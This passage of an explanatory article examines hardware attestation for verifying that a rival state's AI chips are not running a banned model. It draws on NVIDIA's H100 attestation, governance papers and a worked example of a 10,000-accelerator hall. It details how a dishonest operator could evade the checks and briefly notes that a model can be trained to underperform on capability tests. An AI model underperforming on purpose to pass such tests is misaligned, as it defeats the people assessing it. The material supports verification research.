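# Hardware attestation that AI chips are not running a given model

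## The question put to the chips and the technology behind it

Hardware attestation lets a computing device prove to a distant party what it is and which software it started with. The device sends a short, digitally signed report, and the distant party checks the signature instead of taking the owner's word. Companies already rely on this and related security features. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives examples: Google verifies remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, iPhones refuse unauthorized applications, and many video games use a small security device to stop cheating. Since about 2023, researchers have been studying whether rival governments could use the same features to check what each other's AI chips are doing.

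Suppose two rival states agree to stop serving one AI model (the "named model") that both consider too dangerous for general use. Both states keep using their chips for other AI models and ordinary scientific computing. Each wants proof that the named model is not running in the other's data centers, and that proof must be useful even if the other government is lying. The operator, which many papers call the "Prover", owns or runs the chips and makes the claim. The verifier decides whether to believe it. Because the promise is mutual, each state is the operator for its own data centers and the verifier for the other's.

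Published proposals come fairly close to this case. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let states keep using their AI chips under continuous on-site verification. Operators would declare their workloads, and an international body would coordinate reruns of those workloads to check the declarations. The draft deals mostly with forbidden training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a promise not to run a given model. Its list of rules that states might want to verify includes a halt on the large-scale deployment of a model while it poses unmanageable security risks.

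A verifier would want evidence from the hardware because neither a declaration nor tests of the other state's public AI products would be enough. Baker and colleagues point out that a state which holds back alone may weaken its own AI industry and still face the same hazards from everyone else's systems. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain that suspicion alone can give each side a reason to cheat, if each thinks the other is cheating. Baker and colleagues also note that testing public products would miss deployments the public never sees, such as a disinformation farm or a hacking operation, and that a dishonest operator might recognize the test questions and route them to a different model.

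### What it takes to run a model

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. Serving the model, or inference, means running it to answer requests. Software turns the text of a request into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer, and predicts the next fragment of text. It then repeats the process for the fragment after that. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do enormous numbers of these multiplications at once. Examples include Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs.

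Fetching a model's weights takes longer than multiplying by them, so accelerators have their own high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor, and a model in service is kept there. An operator could in principle leave the weights on a disk and load them piece by piece, but the model would run very slowly. A disk system that delivers ten gigabytes a second would take 100 seconds to read the weights of a one-terabyte model once, and a model normally needs a pass over its weights for every fragment of text it writes. Many large models use only part of their weights for any given fragment, but the part changes from one fragment to the next, so all the weights have to be quickly accessible. Checking the chips is worthwhile because a model that answers people at a useful speed occupies a known amount of high-bandwidth memory while it runs.

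Large models do not fit on one AI chip, so engineers split the weights into pieces called shards and put each shard on a different chip. The chips pass intermediate results to one another.

The worked example in the sections that follow is invented, with round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The operator has a single hall of AI servers:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Accelerators in the hall | 10,000 |
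| Servers | 1,250, with eight accelerators each |
| Memory per accelerator | 192 GB |
| Memory per server | 1,536 GB |
| Memory in the whole hall | 1,920 TB |
| Size of the named model | 1 trillion weights at one byte each, or 1 TB |
| Fewest accelerators that can hold one copy | 6 |

One copy of the named model therefore fits inside one server, with 536 GB left over for the intermediate results that each conversation needs. An operator that devoted the whole hall to the model could run a copy in each of the 1,250 servers. A single copy would take up about 0.05 percent of the hall's memory. Either would break the promise, but a check would have to look for very different things in the two cases.

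### One exchange between a verifier and a chip

Suppose the verifier queries one of the 10,000 accelerators to find out what software it is running. If the query goes over an ordinary network, the operator can forge the reply. Remote attestation uses a few cryptographic tools to get a reply that the operator could not have forged.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A standard hash function turns a file of any size into, say, 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with that hash. The named model's terabyte of weights has a hash, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. A hash of a chip's software or settings is usually called a measurement when it is meant to be compared with an expected value.

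A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the message since. This works only while the private key stays secret. Because the chip is kept in the operator's building, the key has to be stored inside the chip where, if the design works, the owner cannot read it.

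That key, together with a small piece of permanent start-up code, forms the chip's root of trust. The verifier has to trust it without proof, because no lower layer checks it. The manufacturer backs it with a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given type.

When the accelerator powers on under secure boot, its start-up code checks that an approved party has signed the firmware, which is the software that controls the chip at a low level. If the signature check fails, the code refuses to start the firmware. Otherwise, the firmware starts and checks the next piece of software in the same way. The hardware vendor normally decides what to approve, though Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a verifier where the vendor is not trustworthy. During start-up, the chip also hashes each piece of software and stores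 these measurements where later software cannot overwrite them. Secure boot is separate from attestation, which lets a remote party find out what software started.

The exchange itself is short. The verifier picks a fresh random number N, called a nonce because it serves only once, and sends it to the chip. The chip joins N to its stored measurements M, signs the two together with its private key k, and sends back N, M and the signature:

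S = Sign(k, N ‖ M)

The verifier makes three checks. It checks S against the chip's public key, and that key against the manufacturer's certificate, to confirm that the report came from a genuine chip. It checks that N is the number it just sent, so that the operator can't record a report while running approved software and replay it later. Finally, it checks M against a list of measurements for software it has approved. If all three checks pass, the verifier knows that a genuine accelerator holding that key started up with approved software and replied after the verifier asked.

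The signed report does not identify the model on the chip. Weights are loaded as data after the software has started, so the report would look the same whether the chip then loaded the named model or a climate simulation. To address this, the verifier can approve only software that records what it loads and runs. The verifier then uses the signed report to confirm that the chip is running approved software, and uses that software's record to check what work the chip has done. Nearly every on-chip proposal for this problem has this two-step structure, which depends heavily on the software keeping an accurate record.

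A state will also not hand its rival the weights of its best models, or its users' conversations, just to prove that it isn't running the named model. A trusted execution environment is meant to solve this secrecy problem. It is an isolated part of the hardware whose code and data even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. A secure enclave is one kind, and the data-center version is called Confidential Computing. As Baker and colleagues describe it, each party encrypts its data and releases it only to one specific program on specific hardware, after reading that program's code. The hardware keeps the program from leaking data or being changed, and a signature at the end confirms that the result came from that program. A verifier could then learn "not the named model" and nothing more. The UK's AI Security Institute has already tried some of these features by running confidential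 safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but all of the partners were willing. CNAS warns that commercial versions generally do not aim to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the machine, and a state that keeps the chips in its own building has both the resources and the access.

### From training runs to deployed models

The idea of using AI chips to verify how they are used began with training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that firmware on each accelerator should interrupt the chip at random moments, copy the shard of weights in its memory to the operator's own storage, and keep a hash of that copy for inspectors. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, take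 the hashes, and require the operator to produce the matching weights and a record of the training that led to them. Shavit assumed an operator who would cheat only if it could still appear compliant, as a state with second thoughts about a treaty it had signed might.

His plan barely addressed deployed models. In a footnote he called inference a particularly straightforward case, since the firmware could take snapshots of a served model's weights in much the same way, but he gave no design for it. Elsewhere in the paper he conceded that once someone has trained a forbidden model, its weights can be copied undetectably and run on consumer GPUs, and he put that problem outside his scope. The two remarks are compatible because snapshots could show only what is in the memory of monitored chips.

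In January 2024, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* called the wider idea "on-chip governance mechanisms" and split it into verification and operating licences. Verification means that a chip's user makes claims about its work that an outsider can check. An operating licence is a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, and the chip stops working without it. The report proposed using these mechanisms mainly for export control in the near term, and possibly later for rules on large-scale training and deployment. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, went a little further in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), suggesting protocols that would let a developer deploy a model only after it had scored well enough on a safety evaluation.

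RAND, the American research organization, published an analysis of such mechanisms the same year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), RAND observed that Nvidia's H100 accelerator already contains counters for operations, memory accesses and power use, which a governance scheme might adapt. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) proposed adding new mechanisms to accelerators for international governance. Its design puts a separate security chip, called a guarantee processor, in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator, where it monitors the instructions and data going in and out.

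Most of this work still focused on training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examined ten methods for detecting two violations, unauthorized training and unauthorized data centers. Neither violation covers a permitted data center that keeps serving a model its operator has promised to switch off.

The 2025 papers added that case. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, included deployments among the things a chip might verifiably report. Baker and colleagues went into more detail. In their scheme, a chip would sign a certificate for each piece of work, and one such certificate could confirm that a particular model had produced a particular text from a particular input. They say a limited version already exists as open-source software, but they expect that operators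 could get around the on-chip methods until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 hardware mechanisms found that the ones treaty verification needs most are the least mature. So the designs for deployed models are recent and largely unbuilt, and they take their basic strategy from earlier work on training. Shavit had proposed identifying the training runs that took place as part of showing that a forbidden one did not. For the hall of 10,000 accelerators, that means accounting for what the chips did run as part of the evidence that they did not run the named model.

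## Stating "not running this model" so that it can be checked

The two states have to agree on what the operator is claiming before a verifier can account for the work in the hall. "We no longer run the named model" does not specify which chips the claim covers, what counts as the named model, what counts as running it, or what period the claim covers. For the hall of 10,000 accelerators, a complete claim might read: "From 1 January to 31 March, none of the accelerators on the attached list computed any output using the named model's weights or weights derived from them."

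A dishonest operator could exploit each of those choices. If the list covers only one hall, the operator can run the model in another. The wording "computed any output" permits a copy on a disk but rules out private use by the operator's own staff, which "offered to customers" would allow. If safety researchers are to keep studying the model, the claim has to name the servers where they may run it. The dates matter because a server can load the model from its disks in under two minutes. An operator that promised only to pass a check every hour on the hour could serve the model for about 58 minutes between checks.

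### Turning a negative into a full account

A chip can sign a record of work it has done, but no signature directly shows that other work never happened. Software on the chip could sign the statement "the named model has not run here", but that would be a conclusion drawn from the software's own log and only as reliable as that log. The statement would not cover periods when different software controlled the chip, or anything run on other chips.

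A shopper trying to prove she bought no wine faces the same difficulty, because a receipt for bread doesn't rule out other purchases. But if she left home with $50, came back with $12, and has receipts for $38 of groceries other than wine, she bought no wine with that money. The proof works because the money was limited and someone counted it before and after the trip.

The limited quantity on AI chips is computing time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a guarantee processor, the separate security chip sealed in with an accelerator, sign a receipt for each piece of work stating what data the accelerator processed and how. A company that runs only scientific simulations could combine a month of receipts into a statement that its chips did no AI work that month. The guarantee processor could also confirm that some chips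 sat idle. The example's hall has 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the receipts would have to add up to that figure.

A verifier could in principle track electricity or copies of the model instead of chips. Baker and colleagues compare several resources and favor chips, which take up a lot of space and serve relatively few purposes. Power plants are also hard to hide, but electricity has many uses. Data and algorithms take up almost no space. The named model's terabyte of weights fits on one ordinary disk drive, so no inspection could show that every copy is gone.

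### The argument and its four premises

Written out in full, the argument for the hall runs as follows:

1. The list includes every chip that the claim covers.
2. The records cover every moment of the period on every listed chip, idle time included.
3. Every record is true.
4. No record describes work by the named model.

Therefore, the named model did not run on those chips during that period.

If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows logically. Baker and colleagues reach nearly the same four premises by starting from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states' nuclear declarations are "correct" and "complete". They divide AI verification into declared and undeclared uses of chips. For declared uses, the verifier has to confirm that the operator did the work it described and that this work obeys the rules. For undeclared uses, the verifier has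 to rule out both secret work on known chips and the existence of secret chips. Baker and colleagues designed the division so that an operator who satisfies all four conditions cannot have broken the rules on a large scale.

If the list omits some chips, the state could run the model on them elsewhere, and the records from the listed chips would not reveal it, even if those records were complete and true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their supply chain instead of relying on searches for secret data centers, arguing that the supply chain is narrow and covert sites may be hard to detect. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

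There is little evidence on how small a site must be to stay hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats detection as possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators). It acknowledges that this figure rests on a single analysis, which doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, and that active concealment needs more study. A verifier might find a hidden site as large as the example's whole hall, but the figure doesn't show that it could find one hidden server.

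An agreement may also leave some chips out on purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets its monitoring threshold at clusters of 16 H100-equivalents. If each accelerator in the example counted as one H100, a server of eight would fall below that threshold and could still hold a full copy of the named model. The draft also anticipates that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, and it would allow less invasive methods at sensitive sites, which a rival would probably suspect first.

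A gap in the records gives the operator the same freedom even on chips the verifier knows about. The operator could restart a server with different software for one night, run the model and discard the evidence, and every record it handed over would still be accurate. Researchers have proposed ways to close such gaps both on the chip and outside it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes a system in which the verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic between a data center and the outside world, and the operator must be able to show later that its declared work matches that traffic.

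A separate problem is that the operator might give the verifier a false record, such as one that describes the named model as a translation service. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring what enters and leaves a cluster is not enough to expose this, because the operator could encode a model's weights in a file that looks like ordinary data. They outline a check in which the operator labels which memory locations hold weights and which hold users' data, and trusted software on the machines compares those labels with the code and the movement of data. They list this check as an unsolved research problem.

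Finally, even if the records are complete and true, the operator may be serving the model without the verifier recognizing it. Baker and colleagues give the example of an operator that openly declares a deployment that lacks a required approval and hopes nobody notices. If the promise covers one particular model, the operator is more likely to alter the model until it no longer fits the agreement's definition.

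No verifier will be certain of all four premises. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent as a level of confidence a verifier might accept. A verifier with equal doubts about each premise would need 97.5 percent confidence in each to be sure of reaching 90 percent overall, because four doubts of 2.5 percent can add up to 10 percent.

An operator that wants to cheat will also attack the premise that is easiest to defeat. Suppose the verifier would catch a hidden chip 90 percent of the time, a gap in the records 95 percent, a disguised model 80 percent and a false record only 60 percent. The operator would falsify records, and the verifier would catch it about 60 percent of the time, however much it improved the other checks. This rule of thumb ignores an operator that combines small violations, such as a few hidden servers and a few unrecorded nights. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a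 margin for such combinations, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

Some promises take less evidence to check. Checking a limit on how many chips a state owns requires only a complete list of chips. Checking that a company runs the model its customers paid for, and not a cheaper one, requires only true records of that work. For a ban on certain kinds of deployment, Baker and colleagues offer a partial shortcut in which the verifier establishes how much computing went to deployment of any kind and examines only that part.

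The shortcut is more useful for checking training than for checking serving. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. Such a set could not contribute efficiently to a large training run spread over many sites, so inspectors enforcing a training ban could mostly skip it. But the slow connection is still fast enough to carry text to and from users, and six of the 128 chips could hold the named model and serve it. A verifier checking that the model is not running would therefore still have to examine these chips.

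### What counts as the named model

The operator can change the model's file in many ways without losing much of what the model can do. It can compress the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, fine-tune it by training it a little further on new data, or distill it by training a new and usually smaller model to imitate the original's answers. It can also encrypt the weights, so that they look like random numbers until the chip decrypts them for use.

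An agreement could define the named model by the hash of its file, descent from the original weights, a size limit, or a score on an agreed capability test. The table shows which altered versions each definition would cover.

| Definition | Compressed copy | Fine-tuned copy | Distilled successor | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact file hash | No | No | No | Only if the check reads the decrypted weights |
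| Descent from the original weights | Yes | Yes | Only if descent includes learning from the original's answers | Yes, though the verifier needs decrypted weights or a full history |
| Size ceiling | Yes, if the ceiling counts weights and not bytes | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Capability | Yes, if it keeps its skill | Yes, unless training has hidden the skill | Yes, if it is as skilled | Yes |

The file hash is precise and easy to check, but it is almost useless against an uncooperative operator. Changing one weight changes the hash. The operator can also reorder the units within a layer and reorder the next layer's weights to match, which changes the hash but leaves the model's answers essentially the same.

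Defining the model by descent covers the disguises that are easiest for the operator. A program with access to both sets of weights could compare them layer by layer, since compression and light fine-tuning leave most weights close to their old values, although reordering the layers would make this harder. The verifier could also ask for the model's history, using the receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose to trace it back to the random numbers from which its training began. However, an operator could honestly say that it has no such history for a model trained before these receipts existed.

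Distillation is harder to fit into this definition. The new model can start from fresh random weights, so it inherits none of the original's weights and is not strictly a descendant. Drafters could extend "descent" to any model that learned from the original's answers. But once a model has been in public use, its answers spread across the internet, and the broader definition would also cover the many unrelated models that will have picked some of them up in training.

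A size ceiling requires the least information from the verifier, who only has to know how large a model is. The drafters have to choose the unit carefully, because storing the named model at half a byte per weight shrinks it from 1,000 GB to 500 GB. It would then fall below a 600 GB ceiling, even though it still has a trillion weights. The records must also show which chips work together. Otherwise, an operator could spread the uncompressed model over six accelerators and declare the pieces, about 167 GB each, as six small models. The ceiling also bans every harmless model of the same size, which may be more than either state is willing to give up.

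Defining the model by capability comes closest to the reason for the promise, since both states object to what the model can do. It is the only one of these definitions that reliably covers a distilled successor with the same skills, and encryption doesn't prevent testing, because the tester needs only the model's answers. But a developer can train a model to do badly on a test, and Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that withstand this a very difficult open problem. Scher and Thiergart say the science of such evaluations is still in its early stages. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying a model's properties and verifying what work chips have done as separate open problems, and a capability rule needs solutions to both.

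Descent is probably the best starting point for a promise about one named model. It covers compressed and fine-tuned versions, which an operator could make quickly and cheaply, and does not cover unrelated models. A distilled successor would need its own clause, most likely with a capability test, and that clause would probably be weaker.

### Lists of forbidden and permitted models

File hashes work well for permitting models but poorly for forbidding them. If the verifier rejects only recorded hashes that match the forbidden model's, the operator can pass by changing one weight. If the verifier instead accepts only hashes it has approved in advance, the same change fails the check because the new hash isn't approved.

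The verifier still has to keep disguised copies of the named model off the permitted list. This is easier than spotting the named model among everything the hall runs, because the verifier can examine each candidate once, before approval. A trusted execution environment could compare the weights without revealing either state's models to the other.

The list has to cover programs as well as weights. A general-purpose program that reads any file and does arithmetic on it could load the named model as data, and the program's hash would still match the approved one. To prevent this, the verifier could limit approval to programs that load only approved weights or do one narrow job, such as a particular climate simulation.

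Ordinary users would bear most of the burden. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on new patient records every week would need 52 approvals a year. Training changes a model's weights at every step, so no list of hashes could keep up with a research group's experiments. The verifier would have to approve the training program and its starting point instead. The list would also show the rival state how many models its counterpart uses and how often it updates them, even if the hashes revealed nothing else.

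Users who do no AI work would face similar demands. Baker and colleagues list several ways to handle them. The users could move to other kinds of chips, or redo the task with a neural network so that the checks for AI models apply. The verifier could develop a special check for their kind of program, such as rerunning a physics simulation between two randomly chosen, adjacent saved states. It could also classify the work as non-AI based on the program's code or how the program moves data. If the work isn't sensitive, users could let inspectors look at it. Each option means delay or expense for people who have nothing to do with the named model.

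Petrie and colleagues suggest that people who can prove that their chips form only small clusters, with limited connections to the outside, might not have to account for their work in detail. To keep exempt users from running the named model, the limit would have to be two accelerators, because three can hold a copy at half a byte per weight. An exemption that tight would help few users of a hall built from eight-accelerator servers.

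Hardware could also enforce the permitted list by refusing to run anything else. Petrie and colleagues point out that this prevents violations rather than just exposing them, but also gives whoever writes the rules great power over the chips at very little cost. Reuel and colleagues worry that governments could also use monitoring against people who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes. A compromise would be to apply the permitted list only to servers that answer outside requests, and the forbidden list, with its broader test of descent, to research machines. The operator would then have a good reason to hide the model among the research machines, so the verifier would need to inspect those more often.

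### No copy at all, or no mass service

"Running" a model could mean one copy answering one question, or a service with millions of users. In the example, six accelerators can hold a copy at one byte per weight. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 GB, so three accelerators with 192 GB each can hold it and leave 76 GB for users' conversations. Either version fits in one server, which is 0.08 percent of the hall.

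Suppose, again for illustration, that one server can handle 200 conversations at once. A public service with 100,000 simultaneous users would then need 500 servers, or 40 percent of the hall, which an operator would struggle to explain as a rounding error. But a government hacking team might need only 200 simultaneous conversations, which a single server could handle.

Random inspection is much more likely to detect a model running on many servers than one running on a single server. If 125 of the 1,250 servers are running the model, a verifier that examines 30 servers at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the 125. If only one server is running it, the same inspection has a 2.4 percent chance of finding that server, and the verifier would have to examine 1,188 servers to raise the chance to 95 percent.

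Baker and colleagues limit most of their analysis to large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for multiple months. They warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Power meters, for example, could miss a small deployment within their margin of error, and whistleblower programs might fail because so few people would need to know about it. On-chip records and network taps might do better, since they could in principle cover every chip's code and data. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether an advanced model has to run at scale to be dangerous.

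The claim that a model is running nowhere is much bigger for a whole state than for one hall. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a rule that covered even tens of AI chips would require a verifier to make sure nobody had secretly gathered 100 gaming cards. The compressed version of the named model would fit on 21 cards with 24 GB of memory each, though it would run more slowly. Checking for such a small set of cards would mean searching homes and offices.

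Proving total absence would be more realistic if the weights were controlled. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to use strong security to keep a model's weights in one data center and to monitor that data center closely. In Petrie and colleagues' version, the guarantee processors log every transfer, so an operator could prove that the weights had only ever gone to a known set of chips. The verifier would then have far fewer chips to check. But this works only if the weights have been controlled since training, because a model that its developer has already served from ordinary data centers may have copies that nobody can trace.

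For a model already in use, the operator could make a stronger promise about the listed chips than about the rest of its territory. It could promise that no copy runs on the listed chips, where signed records might eventually cover every server. Elsewhere in its territory, it could promise only that there is no mass service, which the verifier would check through chip tracking, inspections and its own intelligence agencies.

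## What an AI chip can sign today, and which chip signed it

For the chips on the operator's list, a verifier can start with the signed reports that some accelerators already produce. NVIDIA introduced these reports in its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) as part of its Confidential Computing feature, and kept them in the newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B200). NVIDIA built the feature for customers who rent machines and don't want the owner to read their data. A treaty verifier would instead use it to find out what the owner is doing with the machines.

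NVIDIA's published overviews of the system leave out many details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of the system by intercepting the messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and comparing them with the company's patents.

### One attestation, step by step

An accelerator can't set up this protection alone, because the server's ordinary processor, the CPU, starts the programs and sends the accelerator its instructions and data. NVIDIA's system therefore needs a CPU that can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. The server's administrators can shut down the virtual machine, but they should not be able to read or alter what is inside. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV.

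On an H100, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The accelerator powers on under secure boot and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. NVIDIA's driver, the program in the virtual machine that controls the accelerator, agrees on a shared secret with the chip. Both sides derive session keys from the secret to protect the traffic between them. An H100 uses 44 of these keys for different channels.
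3. The verifier collects five certificates that link the chip's keys to NVIDIA. It replaces the last one, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own trusted copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a fake. It then checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and asks for a report.
5. The accelerator returns a signed report with 64 measurement records. Each record holds a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A further block of data identifies the driver and firmware versions.
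6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected measurements for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the accelerator fails the check.
7. If everything matches, the user of the virtual machine can switch the accelerator to its ready state, and it will accept work.

The signature in step 5 depends on two keys. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each accelerator during manufacture, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. At start-up, the accelerator derives a second key from a secret in its hardware and the measurements of its firmware. It uses the permanent key to certify the second key, then signs reports with the second key alone. A chip that starts with altered firmware derives a different second key and cannot sign with the earlier one.

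Published descriptions differ on when the session keys become available. Gu and colleagues found that an H100 and its driver agree on the keys before attestation, and that the ready state is the later barrier. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the accelerator releases its session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. They measured the speed of the newer B200 and assumed it was secure, so Gu and colleagues' account is stronger evidence, at least for the H100.

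In either case, the barrier protects the user of the virtual machine. In a commercial data center, that user is a customer who distrusts the server's owner. In the hall of 10,000 accelerators, the operator both owns the servers and chooses the software in the virtual machines. The checks that Gu and colleagues describe run inside the virtual machine, so a dishonest operator could install a checking program that approves everything. The rival state would therefore have to collect the signed evidence, check it on its own computers, and know what software the virtual machine contains.

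### What each report contains

The CPU provides a separate signed report, which Intel calls a quote, containing a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. The quote matters at least as much as the accelerator's report, because the virtual machine holds the programs and data before they reach the accelerator and has full authority to configure it. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has in effect compromised the accelerator's protection too.

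The verifier must check that the two reports come from the same server. Otherwise the operator could combine a CPU report from an honest server with an accelerator report from a different server. One way to link the reports is for approved software in the virtual machine to put a hash of the accelerator's report into a software-writable field of the CPU's report.

| | Accelerator's report | CPU's report on the virtual machine |
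|---|---|---|
| Signer | A key that the chip's permanent key certifies | A key that leads back to the CPU's maker |
| Measured contents | 64 records covering firmware and configuration | Software loaded at launch |
| Version details | Driver and firmware | Depends on the CPU's maker |
| Protection against replay | The verifier's nonce | A nonce that the software includes |
| Model weights | No | Only if they are part of the measured software |
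| Work done since start-up | No | No |

If each server in the hall runs one confidential virtual machine, it produces one CPU report and eight accelerator reports. Each time the verifier checks the hall, the servers produce 1,250 + 10,000 = 11,250 reports, a number a computer can handle.

A matching measurement shows that the accelerator started with the firmware NVIDIA intended, but not what that firmware does. Most of the code is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to use patents and intercepted messages to infer what some of the chip's processors do. They also found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands between the driver and one of its processors but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. An attacker who controls the server could change that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

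### What the reports leave out

Neither report would normally identify the named model, because operators load the weights after start-up. The CPU's report could cover the weights if someone built them into the measured software, but operators often store models separately. Asad and Grunseid, for example, kept theirs on a data disk separate from the operating system's disk. Researchers have proposed ways to make a chip attest to a particular model, but these need extra software to measure the weights.

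The reports also describe how the machine started, not what it has done since. Suppose a server restarts at 6 a.m. and answers a challenge at noon. The nonce shows that the answer is from noon, but the measurements in it date from start-up. They contain no list of the programs that ran that morning and no information about the night before.

Protected mode makes that history harder to recover. When the accelerator resets, it deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before anything outside the chip can read it. This keeps one customer's leftover data from the next, but it also means that an operator could serve the named model overnight, reset the accelerator and hand the verifier a clean machine in the morning.

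Even when the accelerator is working, protected mode hides much of it from outside observers. Gu and colleagues tried to read the H100's entire 16 MB control area from the server in both modes. In ordinary mode, 7.94 percent of the positions returned a value other than zero, compared with only 0.02 percent, or 1,042 positions, in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's profiling software also stops tracing the accelerator's activity in protected mode. NVIDIA had good reason to hide these details from a possibly hostile server owner, but under a treaty the restrictions would also hinder an inspector who plugs into the server.

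The operator can avoid all this by switching protected mode off. The setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the accelerator and takes effect at the next reset. Switching is an ordinary administrative task, and Asad and Grunseid did it repeatedly to compare speeds on the same machine. An operator could switch one server to ordinary mode each night, serve the named model, and restore protected mode by morning.

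The more often the verifier sends challenges, the riskier this is for the operator. If the verifier sends one challenge a day at a random time, there is a one-in-three chance that it arrives during an eight-hour night in ordinary mode. Hourly challenges would help, but their times have to stay unpredictable. If the operator knows that exactly one challenge comes in each clock hour, then after answering one at 10:05 it has 55 minutes before the next can arrive. The verifier would do better to choose each time independently of the last, so that a second challenge might come at 10:06.

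Gu and colleagues' findings also suggest a way to show that an accelerator has stayed in protected mode. Changing the mode requires a reset, and a reset destroys the session keys. If approved software in the virtual machine has kept the same session with an accelerator since Monday, the accelerator should have been in protected mode since Monday. The software would have to sign a statement that it had kept the session. Every repair or update that needs a restart would end the session, so the verifier would still have to ask what happened during each restart.

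### The cost of leaving protection on

An agreement could require protected mode at all times, but the operator might object that this would slow its machines. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the effect on speed using a server with eight B200 accelerators. They ran the same work on the same chips and disks, with protection on and off.

| Work on B200 accelerators | Loss of speed with protection on |
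|---|---|
| Serving on one accelerator, well configured | Under 1 percent |
| Serving a 229-billion-weight model on four | About 1.5 percent |
| Serving the same model on eight | About 3 percent |
| Training on eight | 10 to 13 percent |
| Serving with unsuitable software or settings | 30 to 40 percent |

Most of the slowdown comes from communication. The accelerator does its arithmetic at nearly full speed, but each CPU instruction to start a small program has to go through an encrypted channel, which increases the time to send it from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a simplified test of text generation, each step took about 181 such instructions. A step took 2.41 times as long as it did without protection when the instructions were sent separately, but only 1.04 times as long when the software bundled them into one package. Many of the largest slowdowns come from server software that hasn't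 been adapted to do this.

Accelerators that work together also have to encrypt the data they send each other. Training involves a lot of this traffic, and Asad and Grunseid attribute all of training's 10 to 13 percent performance loss to it. They find that matching the number of accelerators to the model's needs reduces the performance loss in serving. The protection also reserves 700 MB of memory on each B200, which would total about 7 TB of the example hall's 1,920 TB.

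At a 3 percent loss, protecting the hall would lose the operator about as much serving capacity as 300 of its 10,000 accelerators provide. That loss is noticeable but a weak reason to refuse. The figures come from a single server and exclude the time that attestation and start-up take, so frequent restarts could increase the loss. They also exclude traffic between servers, which matters little for the named model because it fits in one server. That traffic could matter a great deal for large training runs, so research groups that train models would have a stronger objection.

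These results apply only to NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA confirms that its newest generation, Vera Rubin, supports attestation, but public accounts of the steps mainly describe the H100. AMD's SEV reports cover virtual machines on AMD's CPUs, including the one that hosted Gu and colleagues' NVIDIA accelerator, so they don't show that an AMD accelerator has equivalent protection. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) calls NVIDIA's Hopper system a pioneering commercial platform, and most of the other designs it surveys are research prototypes. CNAS reported that Google remotely checks the chips in its own data centers, but a company checking its own machines doesn't have to convince a rival. To check a hall of Huawei accelerators, a verifier would need keys, expected measurements and a revocation service for those chips, because NVIDIA's certificates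 would be useless.

### Tying a report to one physical chip

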